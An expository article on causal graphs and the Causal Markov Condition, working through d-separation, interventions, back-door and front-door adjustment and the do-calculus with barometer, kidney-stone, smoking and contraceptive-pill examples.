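# Causal graphs and the Causal Markov Condition: explaining complex systems, intervening on them, and interpreting machine-learning models

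## What a causal graph says and what the Causal Markov Condition adds

A causal graph is a diagram in which the nodes are variables, such as air pressure, a drug dose or a person's income, and an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y. The Causal Markov Condition specifies which variables will be statistically independent of which others, and given what information, if the arrows are right. With both, a researcher can test a causal hypothesis against data and can often predict the effect of changing part of a system without actually changing it. Causal graphs are common in epidemiology and the social sciences, and machine-learning researchers now draw them for trained models too.

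The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the diagrams in 1921 as path diagrams. He paired them with linear equations, and social scientists adopted them in that form. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach linked causes to probability in *The Direction of Time* (1956). His common-cause principle says that if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they share a cause, and the correlation disappears among cases where that cause has the same value. In the 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to read statistical independence off a graph, and he presented the method in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). His *Causality* (2000) covers causation itself and the effects of interventions. The philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines developed a very similar framework while working on how to infer causes from data, and published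 it in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993, second edition 2000). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) names *Causality* and *Causation, Prediction, and Search* as the two most influential works in the field.

### Variables, arrows and equations

A variable is anything that can take different values, such as a person's income in dollars, or whether a window breaks (1 if it does, 0 if it does not). If an arrow runs from X to Y, X is a parent of Y. The descendants of X are all the variables you can reach from X by following arrows forwards. The graphs here are acyclic, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable.

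Roughly, X is a direct cause of Y if X makes a difference to Y by some route that does not pass through another variable in the graph. Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on which variables the graph includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a gas grill. In a graph with only the gas knob and the flame, an arrow runs from the knob to the flame. If we add the gas level as a third variable, two arrows replace that one, from the knob to the gas level and from the gas level to the flame. Both graphs are correct, and no experiment could show that the knob is a direct cause of the flame regardless of which variables we include.

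Behind the arrows stand structural equations, one for each variable that depends on others in the model. For the grill they are:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

Here the knob ranges from 0 (off) to 3 (high), the igniter is 1 when pressed, and the meat ranges from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). In the graph, an arrow runs from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on the left. The graph holds less information than the equations because it shows that the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, but not that the two are multiplied. The sides of these equations cannot be swapped as they can in algebra, because the flame depends on the igniter but not vice versa.

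Most systems are less tidy than a grill, so the general form leaves room for whatever the model omits. Each variable Xᵢ gets its value from its parents and an outside influence Uᵢ:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, Uᵢ)

A set of such equations, together with a probability distribution over the outside influences, is a structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) treats the outside influences as a summary of the state of the world beyond the phenomenon under study. In a medical study, they might represent all the ways patients differ from one another. They are the only source of chance in the model, so once every Uᵢ is fixed, the equations determine the values of all the other variables.

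### The Causal Markov Condition in three forms

The condition reads as follows. Given its parents, each variable is statistically independent of every variable that is not its descendant.

Reichenbach called this screening off. Z screens off X from Y when X and Y are correlated but become independent once one knows Z. Under the Causal Markov Condition, a variable's parents screen it off from everything except its own effects. Someone who knows how high the flame is and whether the meat is on the grill learns nothing more about the meat by checking the knob. The condition is named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov. In a Markov chain, which is the simplest case, the present state screens off the future from the past.

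An equivalent form concerns the joint distribution, that is, the probability of every combination of values:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

Under the Causal Markov Condition, the joint probability of all the variables is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition* gives the derivation. If the graph has no cycles, the variables can be numbered so that causes come before their effects. Probability theory alone then permits the expansion P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), in which each factor conditions on all the earlier variables. Those earlier variables include all the parents of xᵢ and none of its descendants, so the parents screen off xᵢ from the rest, which can be dropped. A full probability table for ten yes-or-no variables needs 1,023 separate numbers, but if no variable has more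 than two parents, the product needs no more than 40.

The remaining form, d-separation, is a rule for reading independencies off the picture. It works on paths, where a path is any unbroken run of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A variable on a path is a collider if the arrows on both sides point into it. A set of variables Z blocks a path if

- some variable on the path is not a collider and is in Z, or
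- some variable on the path is a collider, and neither it nor any of its descendants is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then Z d-separates them, and the Causal Markov Condition implies that they are independent given Z. Work by Dan Geiger and by Verma and Pearl in the late 1980s showed that d-separation identifies exactly the independences that follow from the condition.

In the chain Gas level → Flame → Meat cooked, the gas level helps predict whether the meat is cooked, but the Causal Markov Condition implies that it adds no information once we know the state of the flame. In the fork Barometer ← Air pressure → Storm, the barometer and the storm are correlated because both depend on air pressure, but the condition implies that they are uncorrelated among days with the same pressure.

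In Gas level → Flame ← Igniter, Flame is a collider, a common effect of two causes, and conditioning on it creates dependence between them instead of removing it. Suppose the gas is on half the time and the cook presses the igniter half the time, independently. Knowing whether the cook pressed the igniter then doesn't help predict whether the gas is on. But if there is no flame, the probability that the gas is off rises to two thirds, and if the cook did press the igniter, it rises to 1. Conditioning on a descendant of the collider can have the same effect, more weakly. Raw meat is evidence that there was no flame, so observing it also makes the gas and the igniter dependent. People who control for every variable they have measured can create correlations in this way.

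The three forms are guaranteed to agree only if the graph has no cycles. Lauritzen and colleagues proved in 1990 that the screening-off and d-separation forms are equivalent for acyclic graphs, according to *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Deciding Markov Equivalence of Directed Cyclic Graphical Models* (2013). *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (2025) uses a graph of four variables to show that the forms can disagree when there is feedback. Spirtes had found in the mid-1990s that structural equations with cycles can violate the d-separation rule, and *Establishing Markov Equivalence in Cyclic Directed Graphs* (2023) starts from that result for such models. The restriction matters because many systems in biology and economics contain feedback.

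### Why the condition should hold

Arrows alone place no constraints on the data, but Pearl and Verma proved that the Causal Markov Condition must hold if the structural equations are acyclic and the outside influences are statistically independent of one another. *Conditions and Assumptions for Constraint-based Causal Structure Learning* (2021) gives this result as a main reason structural causal models are so popular among people who learn causes from data.

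For any variable Xᵢ, we can order the variables so that all its non-descendants come before it. Each of those earlier variables is a function of its own parents and its own outside influence. If we substitute the equations into one another, each becomes a function of the earlier outside influences only. By assumption these are independent of Uᵢ, so the earlier variables carry no information about Uᵢ. Once the parents of Xᵢ are fixed, only Uᵢ can still make Xᵢ vary, so the parents screen Xᵢ off from its non-descendants, which no longer help predict it.

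The weak point is the assumption that the outside influences are independent. Uᵢ includes every cause of Xᵢ that the graph omits. Omitting a cause of only one variable does no harm, but an omitted common cause of two variables belongs to both of their outside influences and makes those influences dependent. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which an observer sees only the sum X and the difference Y of two dice, U₁ and U₂. Neither X nor Y affects the other, so the graph on X and Y has no arrow, and the condition implies that they are independent. But they are dependent, because the chance of a zero difference is 1/6 overall, while a sum of 2 means both dice show 1 and a zero difference is certain.

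Researchers therefore assume causal sufficiency, which means that the graph includes every common cause of any two of its variables. Where they suspect that this assumption fails, they draw a double-headed arrow between the two variables to mark an unmeasured common cause. The d-separation form of the condition still holds if double-headed arrows count as parts of paths, but the other two forms can give wrong results if one considers only the visible parents.

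According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two founding schools disagree about whether the Causal Markov Condition is a theorem or a hypothesis about the world. Pearl treats it as a theorem. He holds that large-scale systems are deterministic underneath, and that a modeller should keep adding variables until the leftover influences are independent. The model is good enough to use once it satisfies the condition. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines treat the condition more as an empirical assumption that can be expected to hold for well-chosen large-scale variables. They argue that a great many systems satisfy it and that ordinary experiments take it for granted. In a randomised trial, for example, a coin flip decides who gets the drug, so the treatment has no parents in the graph. If the drug does not affect recovery, the condition implies that treatment and recovery are independent.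 Without that implication, a correlation in the trial would not be evidence that the drug works.

The argument from trials is good, but a trial needs the condition only for a variable without parents. Someone could accept that special case and still doubt that a variable's parents always screen it off from its non-effects. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, go further and argue that the general condition is implicit in the idea that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. Other philosophers, notably Nancy Cartwright, dispute the condition for systems that are fundamentally indeterministic.

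### Watching a barometer and pushing its needle

The fork from air pressure to barometer and storm is a standard example in the philosophy of causation, and with numbers attached it shows most of the framework at work. Suppose that the pressure is low on 30 per cent of days. The needle of the barometer falls with probability 0.9 if the pressure is low and 0.1 if it is not. A storm comes with probability 0.8 if the pressure is low and 0.2 if it is not. No arrow joins the needle and the storm, so the factorisation is

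P(pressure, needle, storm) = P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

and five numbers determine the probability of all eight kinds of day. Overall, a storm has probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38.

Suppose somebody sees that the barometer's needle has fallen. Days with a fallen needle make up 0.34 of the total, and days with both a fallen needle and a storm make up 0.23, so the probability of a storm is 0.23/0.34, or about 0.68. The needle is useful because it is evidence about the pressure. Seeing that it has fallen raises the probability that the pressure is low from 0.3 to about 0.79.

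Suppose instead that somebody opens the case and pushes the needle down. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside. It cuts the arrows into that variable and leaves every other mechanism as it was. In the equations, one deletes the line for X and writes X = x in its place. In the factorisation, one drops the factor for X. If the intervention is on Xₖ, the result is

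P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(Xₖ = xₖ)) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ), with i running over every variable except k

for combinations in which Xₖ has the value it was set to, and zero for all others. This is the truncated factorisation. For the barometer it leaves P(pressure) × P(storm | pressure), and the table shows what that does to the eight kinds of day.

| Pressure | Needle | Storm | Nobody touches the needle | Somebody pushes it down |
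|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Down | Yes | 0.216 | 0.24 |
| Low | Down | No | 0.054 | 0.06 |
| Low | Up | Yes | 0.024 | 0 |
| Low | Up | No | 0.006 | 0 |
| Not low | Down | Yes | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| Not low | Down | No | 0.056 | 0.56 |
| Not low | Up | Yes | 0.126 | 0 |
| Not low | Up | No | 0.504 | 0 |

The stormy days in the last column add up to 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38, the same as the probability of a storm before anyone reads or moves the needle. Seeing the needle down raises that probability to 0.68, but moving the needle down leaves it at 0.38. With pressure, observing and intervening give the same result. No arrows in the graph point into pressure, so intervening on it removes none, and the probability of a storm is 0.8 whether one observes low pressure or causes it.

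*A Mathematical Introduction to Causality* (Forré and Mooij, 2025) gives the extreme example of a thermometer whose needle is up exactly when the sun is up. Someone who sees the needle up can be certain that the sun is up. But a cold person who moves the needle by hand will find the sun up half the time, wherever they put the needle. From this, Forré and Mooij draw the informal definition that X has a causal effect on Y if forcing X to some value changes the probabilities of Y.

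The distinction affects which choice is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Cheryl, who on one day in five has a potassium deficiency that she cannot feel. The deficiency tends to make her eat a banana and tends to give her a migraine, but bananas do not cause her migraines. In the example, she gets a migraine on about 65 per cent of the days when she eats a banana and 12 per cent of the days when she does not. Suppose she values a banana at one unit and a migraine at minus twenty. If she uses these percentages to calculate expected value, not eating the banana comes out better. If she treats her choice as an intervention, the chance of a migraine is 26 per cent whether or not she eats the banana, so eating it is better.

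### Pearl's three kinds of question

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. Association questions are about what to expect after seeing something, such as how likely a storm is given that a barometer's needle fell. Intervention questions are about what happens after doing something, such as how likely a storm is if I push the needle down. Counterfactual questions are about how a past case would have gone if something had been different, such as whether yesterday's storm, which came after the needle fell, would still have come if somebody had held the needle up.

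We can answer a counterfactual question with a structural causal model in three steps. First, we use what actually happened to update the probabilities of the outside influences. Next, we replace the equation for the variable that the question changes. Finally, we recompute everything else using the updated probabilities. For yesterday's storm, the update leaves only the states of the world that produced both a fallen needle and a storm. Holding the needle up changes only the needle's equation, and the needle does not appear in the storm's equation, so the storm would still have come with probability 1. If we instead hold the needle up tomorrow, the probability of a storm stays at 0.38. The results differ because, in the counterfactual, we first update on evidence from a world in which nobody intervened.

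This example is easy because the needle has no effect on storms. It is harder to say whether yesterday's storm, which came with low pressure, would have come without it. The probabilities of a storm, 0.8 with low pressure and 0.2 without, do not determine the answer. Suppose the 20 per cent of days that would be stormy without low pressure would also be stormy with it. Then 60 of the 80 per cent of days that are stormy under low pressure would not be stormy without it, so the probability that yesterday's storm needed low pressure is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If low pressure would instead prevent a storm on those 20 per cent of days, then every storm under low pressure needed it, and the probability is 1. Any value in between is also possible, and neither weather records nor experiments on the pressure could narrow the range without further assumptions.

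Such a range can affect the outcome of a court case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ted, a man who worked with asbestos and has lung cancer. Among people like him, the rate of lung cancer is 11 per cent with exposure and 6 per cent without. By the same arithmetic, the probability that he would have escaped cancer without the asbestos is between 0.45 and 1. The standard in American civil law is "more probable than not", or above 0.5, so these figures don't settle whether his case meets it.

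Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. By their Causal Hierarchy Theorem, information from one level almost always leaves questions at higher levels open (the exceptions form a set of measure zero). The barometer example shows this one level down. A graph in which the needle drives the pressure fits the same eight probabilities, but it puts the chance of a storm after someone pushes the needle at 0.68. We know that this graph is wrong from physics and from handling barometers, not from the eight probabilities. Inferring the effects of actions from observations therefore requires causal assumptions, and the graph is a way of writing them down.

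### Explanation as an answer to "what if?"

The same apparatus gives an account of explanation. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, proposes that an explanation answers a range of questions about what would have happened had things been different. His main example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. The textbook derivation ends with E = λ/(2πε₀r), where λ is the charge per unit of length, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant. Woodward thinks the important thing about the derivation is that anyone who has it can work out how the field would change if the wire carried twice the charge or were bent into a circle, and can see that it makes no difference whether the wire is copper or iron. On an older view in philosophy, the derivation explains the field because it deduces the field from a law.

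The barometer shows why the "what if" has to be about interventions. The needle doesn't explain the storm, even though, in an ordinary sense, there would probably have been no storm if the needle had not fallen, since the pressure would probably have been higher. Woodward therefore counts only the differences that an intervention would bring about. To test whether X causes Y, an intervention on X must change X, affect Y only through X, and not be correlated with other causes of Y. A weatherman who pushes the needle down only when the air feels heavy fails the last requirement, and will wrongly conclude that pushing the needle causes storms. An intervention doesn't have to involve a human; a natural process with the right causal history also qualifies.

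Woodward admits that this definition uses causal terms, so it can't reduce causation to something non-causal. But he denies that the circularity is damaging, because one can test whether X causes Y without already knowing the answer, as long as one knows about the intervention and the other causes of Y. This defence seems right, but it means that every causal test depends on other causal beliefs.

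On this account, an explanatory relation differs from a mere correlation because it is invariant, meaning that it still holds when someone intervenes on its variables. The correlation between needle and storm holds while everyone leaves the barometer alone, but breaks when someone pushes the needle. Woodward extends the requirement to systems of equations. Each equation should describe a separate mechanism, so that one could in principle change it without disturbing the rest, an idea he traces to the economist Trygve Haavelmo's 1944 work. The truncated factorisation relies on the same requirement when it drops one factor and keeps all the others.

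Invariance also comes in degrees. An equation that relates a plant's height to water and fertiliser may hold for modest changes in either, but it won't hold if someone heats the plant to 1,000°C. Woodward still counts it as explanatory within its range, and he observes that Coulomb's law also has limits, at distances where quantum effects matter. One relation explains more deeply than another if it holds under a wider range of interventions. This standard is deliberately permissive, because biology and the social sciences have few exceptionless laws but many relations that continue to hold when someone changes one of the variables by a reasonable amount.

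## Kidney stones and smoking: predicting an intervention from records

A doctor choosing between two treatments often has only records of which patients got which treatment and how they fared. The records give her P(recovery | treatment), but her choice depends on P(recovery | do(treatment)). A causal graph sometimes lets her calculate the second from the first.

### Two treatments for kidney stones

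Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, reviewed 1,052 patients with kidney stones. Of these, 350 had open surgery (treatment A) and another 350 had percutaneous nephrolithotomy (treatment B), in which the surgeon reaches the kidney through a small puncture in the back. A treatment counted as a success if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. B did better overall, and it also cost about half as much. But in 1994 Steven Julious and Mark Mullee published a breakdown of the same patients by the size of their stones:

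| | Treatment A (open surgery) | Treatment B (puncture) |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A (open surgery) did better than treatment B for both small and large stones, but worse overall, because surgeons used it mainly for large stones, which are harder to clear. Three quarters of the patients who had A had large stones, compared with 23 per cent of those who had B.

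This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which an association between two variables reverses, appears or disappears when the data are divided by a third variable. It is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, whose own 1951 example is milder. As *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* recounts, half of the patients in his example die whether treated or not, but the death rate is lower among the treated for both men (38 per cent against 43) and women (56 against 60).

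### Back-door adjustment

In the graph for the kidney stones, stone size has an arrow to treatment and an arrow to recovery, and treatment has an arrow to recovery. Treatment and recovery are therefore associated for two reasons. One is the effect of the treatment, and the other is the path Treatment ← Stone size → Recovery. Pearl calls a path of this sort, which starts with an arrow into the treatment, a back-door path. A set of variables Z satisfies his back-door criterion for the effect of X on Y if

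- no variable in Z is a descendant of X, and
- Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

Stone size meets both requirements. The truncated factorisation then gives the formula. The joint probability of size z, treatment x and recovery y is P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z). Intervening on the treatment removes the middle factor, and summing over the sizes leaves

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

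This is back-door adjustment. Of the 700 patients, 357 (51 per cent) had small stones and 343 (49 per cent) had large ones, so

- for A, 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 ≈ 0.83
- for B, 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 ≈ 0.78

The order reverses, and *Causal Confirmation Measures* also favours A, using the same weights. The raw rates are the same kind of sum, but each treatment has its own weights, P(z | x) instead of P(z). For A, the difficult cases have a weight of 75 per cent.

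In a randomised trial, stone size has no arrow into treatment, so P(z | x) equals P(z) and, as *Reconciliation of back-door and front-door adjustments* (2024) shows, the raw rates equal the adjusted ones. Forré and Mooij quote an early proposal for randomisation by the Flemish physician Jan Baptista van Helmont, who in 1648 suggested dividing several hundred sick people by lot to find out whether bloodletting helped, and betting 300 florins on the number of funerals.

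We can satisfy the criterion without measuring the common cause. Suppose surgeons chose the treatment based only on an X-ray reading. The back-door path would then be Treatment ← X-ray reading ← Stone size → Recovery, and adjusting for the reading would block it even if nobody knew the true sizes. But the records must contain patients of every type under both treatments. If no one with large stones had received B, the formula would be missing B's success rate for large stones.

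The kidney-stone figures are weak evidence about surgery, even with the right formula. The adjusted gap of about 5 percentage points has a standard error of about 3, so chance could have produced it. The operations also took place between 1972 and 1985. If surgeons moved from A to B while hospital care was improving, the year of the operation is another common cause, and adjusting for stone size leaves that back-door path open.

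### The same table with another graph

Now suppose that A and B are two drugs, assigned by coin flip, and that the table's rows group patients by their blood pressure a week later, low in the upper row and high in the lower. The numbers stay the same, but in the new graph the arrow runs from treatment to the third variable, blood pressure, which in turn affects recovery.

No arrow points into the treatment, so there is no back-door path to block. Blood pressure is a descendant of the treatment, so the back-door criterion rules out adjusting for it. The right comparison is therefore between the raw rates, 78 per cent for A and 83 per cent for B, and B is better. Drug A left 263 of its 350 patients with high blood pressure, while B left only 80. This difference is part of the drugs' effect, and giving each blood-pressure group the same weight for both drugs would remove it from the comparison.

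*Directed Acyclic Graphs (DAGs)*, a set of teaching slides, likewise puts these numbers in two identical tables and concludes that deciding whether to adjust requires knowing how the data arose. To choose a treatment, a doctor has to know that stone size was set before the operation and that blood pressure was measured after the drug was given, which she could not learn from any statistical test on the table.

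### Smoking, tar and an unmeasured gene

Back-door adjustment fails when nobody has measured the common cause. The standard example is an argument the tobacco industry once used, which *Quantum Causal Models* (2019) describes as the theory that some people carry a gene that makes them crave nicotine and also gives them lung cancer. If so, smokers could have more cancer even if smoking did no harm. Researchers can't settle the matter with a trial, because they can't force people to smoke.

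If the graph has arrows from the gene to both smoking and cancer, and from smoking to cancer, the effect of smoking on cancer is not identifiable. This means the graph and the probabilities of the measured variables don't determine a single value for the effect. The association might come entirely from the gene or entirely from smoking, and the records would look the same. *Smoking (chapter 5)*, a worked example from the graphical-model software library pyAgrum, gets this result, "Effect not identifiable".

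Pearl's solution is to measure a variable between cause and effect. Suppose smoking (X) causes cancer (Y) only by leaving tar (Z) in the lungs, and the gene (U) affects tar only by making people smoke. The graph is then X → Z → Y, with U → X and U → Y. We can then calculate the effect of smoking in three steps.

1. **From smoking to tar.** The only back-door path from X to Z is X ← U → Y → Z with its last arrow reversed, that is, X ← U → Y ← Z. Cancer is a collider on it, so the path is already blocked, and P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x).
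2. **From tar to cancer.** There is a back-door path Z ← X ← U → Y, but smoking is on it and we have measured smoking. Back-door adjustment gives P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′). The mark on x′ is there because this sum runs over smokers and non-smokers alike, whatever value of x we mean to impose.
3. **Joining the two.** Smoking affects cancer only through tar. If we force people to smoke, their tar no longer depends on their genes, so a given level of tar has the same consequences as if we had put it there ourselves. We can therefore multiply the two results and sum over the levels of tar.

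The result is the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

The gene does not appear in the equation, and we can estimate every term on the right-hand side from records. The general front-door criterion has three requirements: Z intercepts every directed path from X to Y, no back-door path from X to Z is open, and X blocks every back-door path from Z to Y. Researchers are still extending the criterion. *Front-door Reducibility* (2025) gives a graphical test for when a larger graph with unmeasured common causes reduces to the standard front-door setting. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) proves results for sets of variables that need not all be children of the treatment.

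### Pearl's invented table

In *Causality*, Pearl applies the formula to a population in which half the people smoke:

| Group | Share of population | Rate of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers without tar | 47.5% | 10% |
| Non-smokers with tar | 2.5% | 5% |
| Smokers without tar | 2.5% | 90% |
| Smokers with tar | 47.5% | 85% |

These data are made up. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Causal Inference*, a blog post built on the example, calls them fictional, and Pearl writes that they are unrealistic and that he designed them to support the gene theory.

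In the raw figures, 85.25 per cent of smokers have cancer and 9.75 per cent of non-smokers. But within each of these groups, people with tar have slightly less cancer than people without it. If we could put tar in everyone's lungs, the rate would be 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 85 = 45 per cent. If we could keep everyone's lungs clear, it would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 50 per cent. Since 95 per cent of smokers have tar and 5 per cent of non-smokers do, the formula gives

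- under forced smoking, 0.95 × 45 + 0.05 × 50 = 45.25 per cent with cancer
- under forced abstention, 0.05 × 45 + 0.95 × 50 = 49.75 per cent with cancer

So in this invented population smoking protects people slightly, and the gene accounts for the large raw gap. That conclusion depends on the rates as well as the graph. An online tutorial, *front door criterion* (2025), uses the same rates but swaps "cancer" and "no cancer", so smoking raises the cancer rate from 50.25 to 54.75 per cent.

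The result depends heavily on arrows that the graph leaves out. The graph has no direct arrow from smoking to cancer or from the gene to tar, and no other common cause of smoking and tar or of tar and cancer. Each omission is doubtful. Cigarette smoke contains harmful gases as well as tar, and a job in polluted air could both leave deposits in the lungs and cause cancer by another route.

The calculation fails if the graph has one more arrow, from smoking directly to cancer. Pearl's table then fits a world in which the gene has no effect. In that world the raw figures are the causal ones, and forcing people to smoke would raise the cancer rate from 9.75 to 85.25 per cent. Without the arrow, the same records imply that forcing people to smoke would have a small benefit.

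### The do-calculus

The back-door and front-door criteria cover two common patterns. For other graphs, we can use the do-calculus, a set of three general rules that Pearl published in 1995. Each rule lets us make one change to an expression if a d-separation holds in the graph after we delete certain arrows. Here W stands for any other observed variables.

- **Rule 1, adding or dropping an observation.** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we delete the arrows into X.
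- **Rule 2, exchanging an intervention for an observation.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we delete the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
- **Rule 3, adding or dropping an intervention.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we delete the arrows into X and then the arrows into Z, sparing any member of Z that still has a descendant in W.

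When the expression contains no interventions, Rule 1 is ordinary d-separation, which follows from the Causal Markov Condition. Rule 2 deletes the arrows out of Z so that only back-door paths remain. If those paths are all blocked, the association between Z and Y is causal, and our prediction of Y is the same whether we observe Z or set it. Rule 3 applies to interventions that have no causal path to the outcome.

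We can derive the kidney-stone formula by applying two rules of the do-calculus. Probability theory lets us write P(y | do(x)) as Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)). Rule 2 turns the first factor into P(y | x, z), because conditioning on stone size blocks the only back-door path. Rule 3 turns the second into P(z), because operating on someone doesn't change how large their stones were beforehand.

Pearl proved that the rules never lead from a true expression to a false one, and conjectured that no others are necessary. Shpitser and Pearl proved the conjecture in 2006, as did Huang and Valtorta, whose proof appears in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012). Completeness means that if an effect is identifiable from the graph, some finite sequence of these steps will turn it into an expression without any do. If no sequence works, no other method can identify the effect from the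 same graph and the same measurements. Identifying it would require new data or a further assumption, such as that the equations are linear.

### "Beware of the DAG"

All these results assume that the graph is right, a point the statistician Philip Dawid has pressed for years. *Beware of the DAG!* (Dawid, 2010), whose title refers to directed acyclic graphs, argues for clearly separating formal causal language from intuitive causal assumptions. A graph can be used just to summarize independencies, and its arrows then have no causal meaning. For example, the barometer's records fit an arrow in either direction between needle and pressure. Someone who fits a graph to the independencies in some records and then reads its arrows as causes has added an assumption, possibly without noticing.

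*What Is a Causal Graph?* (Dawid, 2024) surveys the ways of using such graphs and recommends putting the assumption into the graph by adding nodes for interventions. For the kidney stones, one adds a node F with an arrow to treatment. F records whether surgeons chose the treatment as usual or somebody imposed A or B, and it isn't a random variable. Back-door adjustment then follows from two statements of independence: stone size doesn't depend on F, and recovery doesn't depend on F once we know the treatment and the stone size. The second statement implies that a patient with a large stone who gets A has the same chance of recovery whether a surgeon chose A or a rule imposed it, which a hospital could check.

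Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, replies that the extra nodes are redundant. Suppose a graph has three variables with an arrow between each pair, and a second graph reverses all the arrows. Neither graph implies any independence, so records can't distinguish them, but they differ in which variables an intervention would leave unchanged. Placing F correctly therefore requires already knowing which way the arrows run, and at least part of that knowledge has to come from an expert's judgement. Pearl adds that people find graphs easier to check. After 37 years of using Dawid's notation, he still can't tell whether a list of independencies has left something out, but he can always see whether a graph represents what he knows. He also objects that Dawid's approach excludes counterfactual questions, such as whether asbestos caused a particular man's cancer.

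Pearl is persuasive about how to write causal assumptions down, but this doesn't settle whether they are true. He and Dawid agree that records alone never supply these assumptions. With a graph, a critic can point to a missing arrow and say why it should be there, as with the harmful gases in smoke. In *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023), Richardson and Robins, who work in another tradition, welcome Dawid's insistence on assumptions that are both transparent and testable, and say that similar concerns motivated their own work.

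Records can contradict a graph if it implies an independence that doesn't hold in them, and methods for learning graphs from data start from this fact. But neither the kidney-stone graph nor the smoking graph implies any independence among its three measured variables, so no table of those variables could contradict either graph. A hospital that had measured both the X-ray reading and the true stone size could test whether surgeons chose from the reading alone. If they did, treatment should be independent of true stone size among patients with the same reading. The hospital could also assign the operations at random. If the success rates among similar patients then came out far from 83 and 78 per cent, the graph would probably be missing a common cause, and the year of the operation would be a good candidate to check first.

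## Contraceptive pills and thrombosis: choosing among graphs that fit the data

The kidney-stone graph is complete, meaning that it has an arrow between every pair of variables. A complete graph implies no independencies, so it fits any data. To learn a graph from data, we therefore need a reason to leave arrows out, and the Causal Markov Condition doesn't supply one.

### Why a complete graph always fits

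A graph fits a set of probabilities if every independence that it implies holds in them. We can always build a graph that fits by putting the variables in any order and drawing an arrow from each one to all the later ones. The factorisation for this graph is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any variables. Four variables have 24 orderings, so at least 24 graphs fit any table of probabilities for four variables.

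Forster, Raskutti and colleagues, in *The Frugal Inference of Causal Relations*, point out that the Causal Markov Condition can show that some arrows must be present, but never that an arrow must be absent. They also show that when arrows are deleted one at a time from a complete graph, deleting X → Y adds one independence: Y is independent of X given Y's remaining parents. They call this a basic independency, and every other independence that the graph implies follows from the basic ones. The number of missing arrows is therefore the number of separate claims that data could refute. The barometer graph lacks one arrow, so it implies one such claim, that the needle and the storm are independent given the pressure.

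Even a good principle of economy can't always settle which way the arrows point. The barometer's records, for example, fit an arrow in either direction between pressure and needle, because both graphs imply the same independence. All the graphs that imply exactly the same independencies form a Markov equivalence class. By the test in Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines's *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, two graphs belong to the same class if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. Independencies can identify a class at best, so the principles below are for choosing between classes.

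### Two effects that cancel

In 1976 Germund Hesslow described a case in which a cause has no correlation with its effect. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, a blood clot in a vein. But pregnancy also raises the risk of thrombosis, and the pills prevent pregnancy. If the two effects are equally strong, women who take the pill have no more thrombosis than women who don't.

Suppose that the relations are linear, that each variable has variance 1, and that the outside influences are independent and normally distributed. (Pregnancy is really a yes-or-no matter, but this keeps the arithmetic short.) The equations are

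- Pregnancy = −0.5 × Pills + U₁
- Thrombosis = 0.3 × Pills + 0.6 × Pregnancy + U₂

One more unit of pills raises thrombosis by 0.3 directly and lowers it by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 through pregnancy, so the total effect is zero. Pills and thrombosis are uncorrelated, which in a model like this makes them independent. The true graph has an arrow between each pair of variables, so it doesn't imply this independence.

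The graph Pills → Pregnancy ← Thrombosis has only two arrows and does imply that pills and thrombosis are independent. Pregnancy is a collider in this graph, so pills and thrombosis should become dependent once we condition on it, and they do have a correlation of 0.29 among women with the same pregnancy status. The graph therefore fits the data in every detail, even though its second arrow makes thrombosis a cause of pregnancy.

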